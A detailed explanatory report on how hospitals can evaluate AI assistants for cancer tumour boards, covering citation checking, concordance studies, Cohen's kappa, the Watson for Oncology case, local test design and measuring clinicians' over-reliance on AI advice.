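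Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, gave 20 of the Augsburg board's cases to ChatGPT, which answered without retrieving any sources. It took a median of 15.2 minutes per case, compared with 34.7 for experienced oncologists. The oncologists' time included reading the case, searching the literature and writing the proposal, but ChatGPT's time did not include anyone checking its answer. ChatGPT also proposed a median of three treatments per case where the board had recommended one, and it relied more often on weak evidence, such as laboratory studies. The 19.5 minutes saved would leave 6.5 minutes to check each of the three treatments.

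An AI assistant that can search the literature may still cite articles that are irrelevant or don't exist. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, Berman (2025) connected Llama 2, an old and small model, to PubMed and tested it on cases from the board in Tübingen. Seventeen per cent of the references did not exist. Board members judged 87% of the real articles irrelevant when software wrote the query from the diagnosis and the mutation, and 68% when a clinician wrote it. The share of treatment suggestions that made no sense also fell, from 53% to 38%. There were few cases, but the improvement is plausible because a clinician knows what to ask. For one patient, the board had chosen trastuzumab deruxtecan partly because the patient had already received trastuzumab, which the automatic query did not mention.

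Newer models also hallucinate citations. In a prospective study, researchers in India tested versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and DeepSeek on cases that a national molecular tumour board discussed between July 2025 and January 2026. In the 80 cases that allowed a comparison, the systems' agreement with the board ranged from 55% to 88%, and agreement was highest where the evidence was strong. Citation hallucination rates ranged from 36% to 49%, and the system with the highest agreement still had a rate of 41%. A sensible treatment recommendation therefore doesn't show that the reference cited for it is sound.

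### Checking one citation

Schmutz and colleagues printed ChatGPT's full answer for the Augsburg patient with rectal cancer. It claimed that the mutation EGFR E758K "may suggest sensitivity to EGFR inhibitors" such as cetuximab, and cited one source for this. A clinician can check it with four questions.

1. Does the source exist? Yes. It is a 2012 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Montagut, Dalmases and colleagues.
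2. Does it say this? No. According to its title, the paper describes a mutation that makes colorectal cancer *resistant* to cetuximab. That mutation is also a different one. It affects the part of the EGFR protein outside the cell, where cetuximab attaches, whereas E758K affects the part inside.
3. Does it apply to this patient? Hardly. The type of cancer is right, but the paper deals with resistance that appeared during cetuximab treatment of metastatic disease. This patient had stage IIIC cancer, which has not spread to distant organs, and had received only chemotherapy.
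4. Is it still current? The paper was nine years old when the board discussed the case in 2021. The clinician should look at the latest rectal cancer guideline and at the mutation's entry in OncoKB, a database that grades the evidence linking mutations to drugs.

The title alone shows that the claim fails at the second question, so the clinician could stop there. Other references in the same answer fail at the third. ChatGPT suggested the drug ruxolitinib for a mutation in the JAK1 gene and cited a review that mainly concerns myeloproliferative neoplasms, a group of blood diseases. For tissue tests in rectal cancer, it cited a breast cancer guideline.

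As with summaries, following the links will not reveal omissions. This tumour also had the mutation POLE P286R, which typically causes very many further mutations and can make a cancer respond to immunotherapy. It was arguably the most important finding on the list, yet none of ChatGPT's recommendations mentions it. The clinician should therefore check whether the answer covers each of the patient's mutations.

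### Systems that tie each claim to its evidence

Some developers now try to build such checks into the software. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for brain tumours in which separate agents handle the scans, the tissue, the genetics, the guidelines and the treatment plan. The agents have to communicate through a shared ledger, where they submit single claims, each with its evidence, the period for which it holds and any conditions that must be met before anyone acts on it. The ledger also records when a newer pathology report or guideline replaces an older one. A critic agent looks for missing evidence, outdated sources and contradictions. A "safety governor" then releases each recommendation, adds a qualification, defers it to a human or blocks it.

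Liu and colleagues tested the system on 360 cases, some from public data and others written by experts. The action score in the table is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the recommended actions. Evidence entailment measures how well the cited evidence supports the claims.

| System | Action score | Evidence entailment | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.612 | 0.674 | 14.2% |
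| Model with retrieval | 0.659 | 0.781 | 11.3% |
| Agents with ledger and critic | 0.741 | 0.883 | 6.8% |
| Full system with safety governor | 0.772 | 0.914 | 3.9% |

In another test, the researchers replaced a current guideline passage with an older version. Harmful recommendations rose from 3.9% to 7.2%, so recording guideline versions did not fully protect the system from outdated advice. When they deleted a decisive finding from the record, the system deferred 84.2% of the unsafe cases.

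The paper has faults that make these numbers hard to rely on. Liu and colleagues report that the system without its governor scores 0.741 with 6.8% harmful recommendations in one comparison and 0.776 with 11.7% in another, although they describe both the same way. If the second result is correct, the governor prevents harm but does not improve the action score. The six references cited for a statement about glioma guidelines are also wrong. They are papers on language models, and the actual guidelines appear elsewhere in the list. The ledger is still a good idea, and a hospital could ask a supplier for something like it, but there is little evidence that it works.

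HemaGuide, a Heidelberg agent for blood cancers, has stronger evidence behind it. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turns the case documents into a structured summary and then chooses one of three modes. ASCO AI in Oncology (2026) explains in *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* that the first mode follows guideline flowcharts. The second looks up similar patients among more than 2,000 earlier tumour board cases and searches the literature. The third interprets mutations. This division seems sensible, because there may be no flowchart for a patient whose leukaemia has returned for the third time.

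HemaGuide's recommendations agreed with the board's in 81.8% of 555 cases from a second hospital. In a one-month silent trial, in which the software ran alongside the board without influencing it, agreement was 82.8% in 64 consecutive cases. Across these and 45 earlier test cases, the researchers found hallucinations in two of the 664 cases (0.3%). That is far below the Indian rates, but the Heidelberg study counted cases, while the Indian study counted citations. HemaGuide's curated flowcharts and cases probably also helped keep its rate low.

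A past case in the store records what a board chose, which may not be what worked, and it may date from before a better drug existed. A tool that looks up past decisions will also tend to agree with boards that think alike, so high agreement is partly expected. The result from the second hospital makes it less likely that the tool merely copies local habits. Clinicians who see a past case cited should still ask when the board decided it and how the patient did afterwards. The team is preparing a clinical trial to find out whether HemaGuide improves care and long-term outcomes, according to *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*, a statement from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ).

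## Testing the tool's treatment recommendations

Figures such as HemaGuide's 81.8% come from concordance studies, which measure how often an AI assistant recommends the same treatment as the tumour board. A good tool will score well in such a study, but a mediocre one may too if the study sorts treatments into broad groups or if most of the patients needed the same treatment.

### How a concordance study works

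Researchers take cases that a board has already decided, remove the decision and give the rest of the file to the model with a fixed prompt. They sort the board's decision and the model's answer into the same categories, then divide the number of matches by the number of cases.

The result depends heavily on the categories. Suppose the board and the AI both recommend chemotherapy with radiotherapy for the invented woman with stage IIIA lung cancer, but only the board allows for the radiation her right breast received in 2013.

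| What the study compares | Board | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of treatment | Cure | Cure | Match |
| Type of treatment | Chemotherapy with radiotherapy | Chemotherapy with radiotherapy | Match |
| Details of treatment | Radiotherapy plan that spares tissue treated in 2013 | Standard radiotherapy plan | No match |

Only the finest comparison picks up the difference that could injure her.

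In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues sorted initial treatments for pancreatic cancer into five broad categories. ChatGPT-5.2 chose the same category as the tumour board in 119 of 125 cases (95.2%). The categories did not cover the choice of drugs, their order or their dose, and the stage of the cancer often leaves only one sensible category. For example, patients whose cancer has spread to other organs normally start with drug treatment, and the model matched the board in all 22 such cases. The researchers did not test a simple flowchart on the same patients, so it is unclear whether the model did better than one. Three specialists gave the model's answers an average of only 3.21 out of 5 for comprehensiveness.

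The 125 patients were also a selected group. The board had discussed 269 cases, but the study included only untreated patients with sufficiently complete records. The researchers did not record why they excluded each of the other 144. If the model had matched the board in half of the excluded cases, its agreement across all 269 would have been 71%.

In two other studies, the agreement rate depends heavily on whether partial matches count. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 Thinking with German guidelines in 30 patients who had undergone surgery. The model agreed fully in 21 cases (70%). In four more, it chose the right main treatment but differed on a detail, such as its duration. Counting those as matches would raise agreement to 83%. In the Hyderabad study of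 106 cases, ChatGPT and the board agreed fully in 54.7% and partly in another 33%, for a combined 88%. According to ESMO Daily Reporter, agreement in that study was highest on the aim of treatment and lower on the choice of drugs, as in the table above.

### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Even with sensible categories, agreement can be high just because the board recommends one treatment in most cases. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 107 consecutive cases from a South Korean board for cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 cases, surgery in 25, and radiotherapy, surveillance or further tests in the remaining five. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board in 72% of cases. The models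 matched the board in 59% to 72% of cases, averaged over four attempts at each case.

This comparison is fair because Jo and colleagues sorted the board's and the models' plans into the same five categories by first treatment. But sorting by first treatment makes some plans look more different than they are. If the model recommends chemotherapy to shrink a tumour before surgery and the board recommends operating at once, Jo and colleagues count this as a disagreement, although both plans include surgery.

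Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the board's share of each category multiplied by the model's share of the same category, summed over all categories. The program that always answers "chemotherapy" has a share of 1 in that category and 0 in all the others, so its chance agreement is 0.72 × 1 = 0.72. Its kappa is (0.72 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0, meaning it agrees with the board no more than chance would predict. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

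GPT-4o's first answers matched the board in 78 cases, one more than the program. But GPT-4o's answers varied from patient to patient, which lowers the chance agreement to 0.521. Its kappa is (0.729 − 0.521) ÷ (1 − 0.521) = 0.434. The table gives the figures for each model's first answer, with chance agreement calculated from the published agreement and kappa.

| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
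|---|---|---|---|
| Always "chemotherapy" | 72.0% | 72.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 52.1% | 0.434 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 49.6% | 0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 54.2% | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 41.9% | 0.115 |

One study can find lower agreement than another but a higher kappa. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 matched a board in Aachen in 66% of 50 patients with liver cancer, with a kappa of 0.604. The board spread its decisions over about ten options, including transplantation and several local treatments, so chance agreement was only about 14%. A hospital that reads "73% agreement" in a brochure should therefore ask for the kappa, or at least for the share of patients who received the most common treatment.

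Kappa in this form still counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a harmless extra scan or a missed chance of cure. Looking at each treatment separately is therefore useful, as the gap between Gemini and MedGemma on active surveillance showed. All four models in the Korean study did worse on surgery, with F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.52, than on chemotherapy, with 0.62 to 0.84. The surgery results matter most because surgery is often the only chance of curing these cancers.

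The models' answers also varied when Jo and colleagues submitted each case four times, each time in a new session. On average, GPT-4o's later answers fell into a different category from its first in 30% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro's in 13%. When the researchers used each model's most frequent answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the board rose from 48.6% to 66.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-4o as the best model. A clinician who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer is the model's usual one.

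### Why the board is an imperfect reference

A concordance study treats the board's decision as the right answer, but boards can disagree with each other. Jo and colleagues cite studies in which several boards reviewed the same patients with pancreatic cancer and disagreed about whether surgeons could remove the tumour. In their own data, all four models disagreed with the board in 17 cases. This happened more often when agreement among the board's members was low, although that was true of only seven of the 107 cases. It never happened in the 31 cases with a clearly inoperable tumour.

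The board may also have known things that were not in the file, or decided before a better treatment existed. The Aachen board's decisions date from 2022 and 2023, but both models came out in 2026. A disagreement can also reflect a model's caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second model in that study, recommended more tests for 22 of 50 patients with bile duct cancer, while the board had recommended them for three. The agreement rate does not show how many of those tests would have been worthwhile. Palzer and colleagues say they do not treat concordance as a measure of correctness.

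Treatment recommendations can also be checked against guidelines. Krollmann and colleagues did this for both the board and the model, and each fully followed the German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases, though not always the same ones.

| | Model followed the guideline | Model departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Board followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Board departed from it | 4 | 5 |

If the board's and the model's departures from guidelines were unrelated, we would expect about three to occur in the same patients (9 × 9 ÷ 30 = 2.7). Five did, which suggests that the board and the model tend to depart from guidelines in the same cases, though with so few cases this could be chance. They probably do so because some cases are hard. Many of the model's major departures concerned chemotherapy after surgery in cases where the guideline allows either treatment or surveillance.

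A departure may be right for a frail patient, so these nine cases are not necessarily mistakes by the board. But the overlap is still a problem if the AI is meant to be an independent check. If the board and the model make the same mistake, it counts as a success in a concordance study, and in the meeting the AI's agreement will reassure people who should have doubts.

### The Split study

Another way to avoid the problem is to have outside experts grade both the board and the model. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues did this with 100 lung cancer cases from the University Hospital of Split in Croatia (*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, 2026). Two lung oncologists from other hospitals scored the board's decisions and the answers of GPT-5-Thinking and DeepSeek from 1 to 5, without labels showing the source of each. The board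 did not know about the study during the first 50 cases. For the other 50, it knew that its decisions would be compared with an AI's, but this made no clear difference to its scores.

| | First 50 cases | Second 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Board, overall grade | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, average of three grades | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, treatment only | 4.82 | 4.46 |

GPT-5-Thinking scored higher than the board in both halves. This is better evidence than agreement alone, because a concordance study can't show that a model did better than the board. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the board received one overall grade, while the model's score averages its grades for scans, tissue tests and treatment. The model got nearly full marks for scans and tissue tests, where it is fairly easy to suggest one more reasonable test. If only its treatment grade is counted,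 its lead over the board's overall grade in the second half shrinks from 0.45 to 0.12.

Most of the model's grades were close to 5, so the scale could not separate its good plans from its excellent ones (a ceiling effect). The board's grades varied more, but the two graders gave the board the same grade in only 31% of cases. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.17. One grader gave the board an average of 4.26 and the other gave it 3.30. After discussion, the final grades averaged 4.24. The size of the AI's lead therefore depends a good deal on who did the grading.

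Removing the labels may not have hidden the source, because GPT-5-Thinking wrote about 1,400 tokens per case in fixed sections and a board's note is usually much shorter. Viculin and colleagues suggest that an answer that reads like a full checklist may score well on such scales.

The models also received only written reports from the radiologists and pathologists who had interpreted the scans and tissue samples. These were real reports, sometimes incomplete or out of order, which makes the test more realistic than one with tidy vignettes. The test did not assess whether a model could replace these specialists or notice a mistake that a radiologist might spot by looking at the scan again.

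The models also gave some dangerous advice, despite their high average scores. GPT-5-Thinking scored 2 or less for treatment or usefulness in three of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 16. In one of these cases, a model recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot in a large vessel, without discussing the risk. In others, the models proposed intensive treatment for suspected spread to the lymph nodes without first advising a biopsy to confirm it. The researchers did not examine the board's worst decisions in the same way, so the study cannot show whether the models or the board gave safer advice.

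### OpenTumorBoard

The results from OpenTumorBoard, the collection of 611 recorded cases that includes the 71.8 Gy patient, look much worse for AI. Li and colleagues gave 14 models a summary and slides for each of 184 cases set aside for testing. Each model had to simulate the whole discussion and reach a conclusion. Another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, then compared that conclusion with the real board's and scored it from 1 to 5.

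| Model | Match with the board's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.78 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.52 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.15 |

The other seven models scored between 1.43 and 2.41. A score of 3 means the model kept the board's overall plan but missed or changed one substantial part, and a 2 means the patient's treatment would have been meaningfully different. The best models averaged a little below 3.

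Models beat a board in Split but fell far short in OpenTumorBoard partly because the studies measured different things. The Split graders judged whether a recommendation was good. OpenTumorBoard's AI judge scored only how closely the conclusion followed the board's, and was told to count any decision the board had not made as an alteration. Recommending a sensible extra scan could therefore raise a model's grade in Split and lower it in OpenTumorBoard. The OpenTumorBoard cases were probably harder too. They come from meetings that hospitals put on YouTube, and more than a third of the discussions concern cancer that has spread.

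Nobody has yet checked the AI judge's scores against those of clinicians. Three doctors reviewed a sample of the benchmark and confirmed that it recorded the boards' conclusions accurately, but they did not grade the models' answers. The scores are useful for ranking models on the same task, but a model scoring 2.78 does not necessarily give bad advice, because some of its departures from the board's conclusions may have been improvements.

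### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that predates today's LLMs, had one of the highest concordance figures ever published, but IBM has since withdrawn it. The tool analysed more than 100 details about a patient and sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". According to The Hospitalist, its developers at IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, supplied it with national guidelines, the centre's own guidelines, selected papers and more than 1,000 training cases.

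A hospital in Bangalore compared Watson's advice with its tumour board's decisions for 638 patients with breast cancer. Watson gave its answers in 2016, but the board had decided some of the cases as early as 2014. At first they agreed in 73% of cases. The board then reviewed the other cases again without seeing Watson's advice, and agreement rose to 90% in the results presented in 2016. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported a final figure of 93%.

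A second review was reasonable because new treatments had appeared since the board's first decisions. But the same was true for the 466 patients on whom the board and Watson had agreed, and reviewing those cases again might have led the board to depart from Watson's advice in some of them. Because the board reviewed only the disagreements, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

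The scoring was also generous. Watson could list several treatments, and the study counted a match if the board chose any that Watson had labelled "recommended" or "for consideration". In the original comparison, agreement was 79% for cancer that had not spread but 46% for cancer that had, where doctors had more treatments to choose from. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

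Later in 2018, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* described internal IBM slides that listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them largely to Watson's training. IBM and the New York doctors had trained Watson on a small number of invented patients, and its advice reflected the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. If the slides were right, the Bangalore study partly measured how similarly doctors in two hospitals treat breast cancer.

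IBM disputed the report, and Morris (2018) noted in *Fortune* that no patients had been harmed. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe advice had probably come up in system tests, and that the training had originally used real patients' data. Even if that is right, a system with 93% agreement in one study produced unsafe advice elsewhere. Both findings can be true because a concordance rate doesn't measure how bad the remaining 7% of recommendations are.

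Hospitals gradually dropped the product (TechTarget), and in January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners (AIwire, 2022).

### How to run a local test

A hospital considering a tool will rarely find a published study of the same model on similar patients. It can run its own test and design it to avoid the faults in the studies above.

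1. Use consecutive cases. Take every patient the board discusses over a set period, including those with incomplete records, and log the reason for each exclusion. Give the tool the documents that the board had before the meeting. The simplest way is a silent trial like HemaGuide's.
2. Fix the categories in advance. Choose them finely enough to separate plans that would have different consequences for a patient. Report kappa and the share of the most common treatment next to the agreement rate.
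3. Fix the model version. Record its exact name, the settings, the prompt and the date of every query. Consumer chat services are unsuitable, because the supplier can change the model without notice. ChatGPT's standard setting for GPT-5.2, for instance, chose between two variants without telling the user. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the validation when the version changes.
4. Run every case at least three times, each in a new session. In the Aachen study, all cases went through the same chat, where earlier patients could have influenced the answers about later ones. Count how often the recommendation changes.
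5. Blind the graders. Two specialists, preferably from another hospital, should grade the board's decision and the AI's separately on the same scale. Someone else should first rewrite both in the same short format so that length and style do not reveal the source. Report how well the graders agreed before they discussed their scores.
6. Review agreements as well as disagreements. A random sample of the matching cases will show whether the board and the tool share mistakes, which the Watson study could not detect.
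7. Grade every error by the harm it would cause if the clinicians followed the advice. Whether they would notice the error is a separate question that needs a different test.

Four grades of harm are probably enough:

| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | A reasonable board could choose this plan | Surveillance where the guideline makes chemotherapy optional |
| Minor | The patient's treatment would not change | Right drug, wrong reason |
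| Moderate | Delay or avoidable side effects | A repeat biopsy that adds nothing |
| Serious | Lasting injury, death or a lost chance of cure | A second full course of radiotherapy after 71.8 Gy |

Thorough grading takes a long time. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026), an oncologist checked every claim in ten treatment plans written by a system based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The oncologist found 75 errors, including 15 wrong recommendations, 12 missing ones and 17 cases of sound advice with an incorrect justification. Each plan took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes to check, so two graders would need more than 300 hours in total if both checked the same 100 cases. Judging only the recommendation and its possible harm should be much quicker, and the hospital can save the full check for the disagreements and the sample of agreements.

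If the graders find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. With 300 cases, the upper limit falls to about 1%. For a board that discusses 30 patients a week, a 3% rate would mean almost one patient a week. The hospital should decide before the test what rate of serious errors it would accept, because a high agreement figure makes it tempting to explain away the errors afterwards.

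## Measuring over-reliance on AI advice

Testing an AI assistant on past cases tells a hospital roughly how often the tool gives bad advice, but not how often its clinicians would follow that advice. If a tool makes a serious error in 3% of cases, the harm depends on how many of those errors specialists catch. Measuring over-reliance means comparing what clinicians decide after seeing the advice with what they would have decided without it.

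### What to record

The simplest method needs four entries per case:

1. the clinician's own answer, written down before the advice appears
2. the AI's advice
3. the clinician's final answer
4. the right answer, which people who take no part in the test should settle beforehand

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a review, recommends recording the first three and counting changes in both directions. In one experiment it describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound tool. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before the AI's advice and 69.2% after it. These two percentages alone cannot show whether the AI changed few recommendations or spoiled about as many as it corrected.

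Clinicians can over-rely on the AI only when their first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and under-rely on it only in the reverse case. If the radiation oncologist treating the invented woman with stage IIIA lung cancer first plans to spare the tissue treated in 2013 and then adopts the AI's standard plan, the advice caused the error. If the oncologist, like the AI, had overlooked the 2013 treatment from the start, the final plan would be just as dangerous, but the advice would not have changed it.

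Unless clinicians give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, a study can't distinguish errors the AI caused from errors they would have made anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendations. The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Some would presumably have made the same mistakes unaided, so the 50% overstates how many errors the AI caused. Participants also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, yet still accepted half of the wrong ones, so a trust questionnaire can't replace recording decisions.

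Several treatment plans may be acceptable for the same patient, so the reference answer should list every plan that a competent board could choose, and a switch between these plans should not count as an error. Writing down an answer before seeing the advice may also make clinicians reluctant to change it. If the tool will normally show its advice at the start, it is better to randomly assign clinicians to see the advice or not and compare the two groups.

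### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a clinician reviews 100 cases. The AI is right in 80 and wrong in 20.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right before the advice | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Switches from right to wrong | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Clinician right after the advice | 70 | 9 | 79 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, and a hospital that measured only this would call the tool a success. But the clinician had 15 correct answers in the cases where the AI was wrong, and gave up six of them:

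over-reliance rate = 6 ÷ 15 = 40%

The under-reliance rate is based on the 20 cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right. The clinician kept the wrong answer in ten of them, so the rate is 50%. Researchers often report the complements of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of correct answers the clinician kept despite wrong advice, here 60%. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong answers the clinician corrected after correct advice, here 50%.

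The four-point gain is real and may be a good reason to use the tool, but it is a net figure. With the AI, ten patients got a better plan than they would have without it, and six got a worse one. Whether the better plans outweigh the worse ones depends on the cases, since correcting ten follow-up intervals would not make up for mistakenly recommending a second full course of radiotherapy for one patient.

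The clinician ends up with 79 correct answers, one fewer than the AI alone. Following the AI only when it was right would have given 95, because at least one of them was right at the start in 95 cases.

The gain also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the clinician has the same habits and is still right 75% of the time before the advice, but the AI is wrong in 40 of 100 cases. The clinician would correct 7.5 errors on average and lose 12 correct answers, so accuracy would fall from 75% to 70.5%. Gains and losses cancel out when the AI is wrong in just under 30% of cases. An accuracy gain measured on all patients may therefore not hold for a board that discusses only the difficult ones.

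A hundred cases are too few for a precise estimate. If physicians gave up six of 15 correct answers after wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the over-reliance rate runs from about 16% to 68%. If they gave up 40 of 100, it would run from about 30% to 50%. At the error rate in this example, it would take more than 600 cases to find 100 in which the physician is right and the advice is wrong, and far more with a tool that makes fewer errors. Most experiments therefore plant errors in the advice.

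### How the choice of denominator changes the rate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. One common DNA sequencing method needs at least that share of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample that has less, the laboratory may miss a mutation, and a molecular tumour board would then work from a false negative.

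In 560 assessments with AI, the experts crossed the 25% line in the AI's direction 67 times. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error and 38 spoiled a correct answer. One can describe the 38 harmful switches in several ways:

- 38 ÷ 560 = 7% of all assessments, which is the rate Rosbach and colleagues report
- 38 ÷ 67 = 57% of the switches towards the AI
- 38 ÷ the number of correct first answers that met a wrong AI estimate, which is the over-reliance rate as defined above

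The 7% is a share of all cases, including those in which no harmful switch could occur because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the AI gave wrong advice in 200 cases that experts had first answered correctly, the over-reliance rate among those cases would be 19%. With 100 such cases, it would be 38%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate fits an earlier review, which found 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. These rates are directly comparable only if the studies used the same denominator.

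*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports 1,300 assessments of ear images by clinicians who gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so wrong advice cannot explain the change. The other 13 changes followed wrong advice and made up 1% of all assessments. But the published counts imply that clinicians received wrong advice after only 41 to 46 correct diagnoses (the 13 they gave up and the 28 to 33 they kept). The over-reliance rate among those cases was therefore around 30%.

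In the third study in the table, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant.

| | Harmful switches | Share of all assessments | Share of correct answers that met wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 6 | 6% | 40% |
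| Pathology (Rosbach and colleagues) | 38 | 7% | Depends on how many there were |
| Ear disease | 13 | 1.0% | 28–32% |
| Dermatology (Küper and colleagues) | 82 | 1.5% | 14% |

The dermatologists look slightly worse than the ear specialists and residents when measured by the share of all assessments, but their over-reliance rate shows that they resisted wrong advice about twice as well. The ear study's overall share is low mainly because its AI was seldom wrong when the clinician was right. A hospital needs the share of all assessments to estimate how many patients the present tool would harm, and the over-reliance rate to judge how well clinicians would cope if the tool got worse, for example after an update or with unusual patients.

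The pathology study also shows that an AI can improve average accuracy and still do harm at a decision threshold. With AI, the experts' estimates were 1.8 percentage points closer to the truth without time pressure and 3.1 points closer with it, but harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. This is possible because changing an estimate from 80% to 65% can remove a large error without affecting the sequencing decision, while a change from 27% to 23% alters the decision.

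Some of the 38 harmful switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who says 27% one day may say 23% two weeks later without any advice. A comparison group that made both estimates without AI would show how often that happens.

### Measuring anchoring and time pressure

Estimates on a scale also allow researchers to measure anchoring, the pull of the AI's figure on the clinician's. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

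weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 10% and the pathologist settles on 20%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (20 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means the pathologist fully adopted its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure and found an average weight of 0.51. Poor AI estimates had less influence than better ones, but they still had some.

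A weight of 0.5 is sensible when the two estimates are independent and of similar quality, because it averages them. It is a problem if the clinician gives bad advice nearly the same weight as good advice. The measure could suit a board's estimates of survival or the chance of recurrence, but it does not work for a choice between surgery and chemotherapy, which have no midpoint.

The pathologists made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without it, at 19 in 280 assessments in each condition. But when they happened, the final estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The pathologists also gave the AI's advice more weight under the countdown, on average 0.54 compared with 0.48. The size of the effect may differ in a board with three minutes per patient, where the time pressure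 is of a different kind, but there is little reason to expect hurried members to be more critical than relaxed ones.

### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues under-relied on AI advice more often than they over-relied on it. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%) and lost the other 82 correct answers through over-reliance. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), which left 1,245 errors uncorrected. Their accuracy improved by only about one percentage point.

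In both the dermatology and pathology studies, more experienced doctors relied on the AI less. This probably gave the experienced pathologists some protection, since harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones in their study, but it meant that experienced dermatologists missed out on good advice. Training that only teaches doctors to be more sceptical could therefore do more harm than good in a group like the dermatologists.

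*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians also gained little from a language model. Fifty physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult diagnostic vignettes. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions. The trial did not measure which, so it is weaker evidence of under-reliance than the dermatology study.

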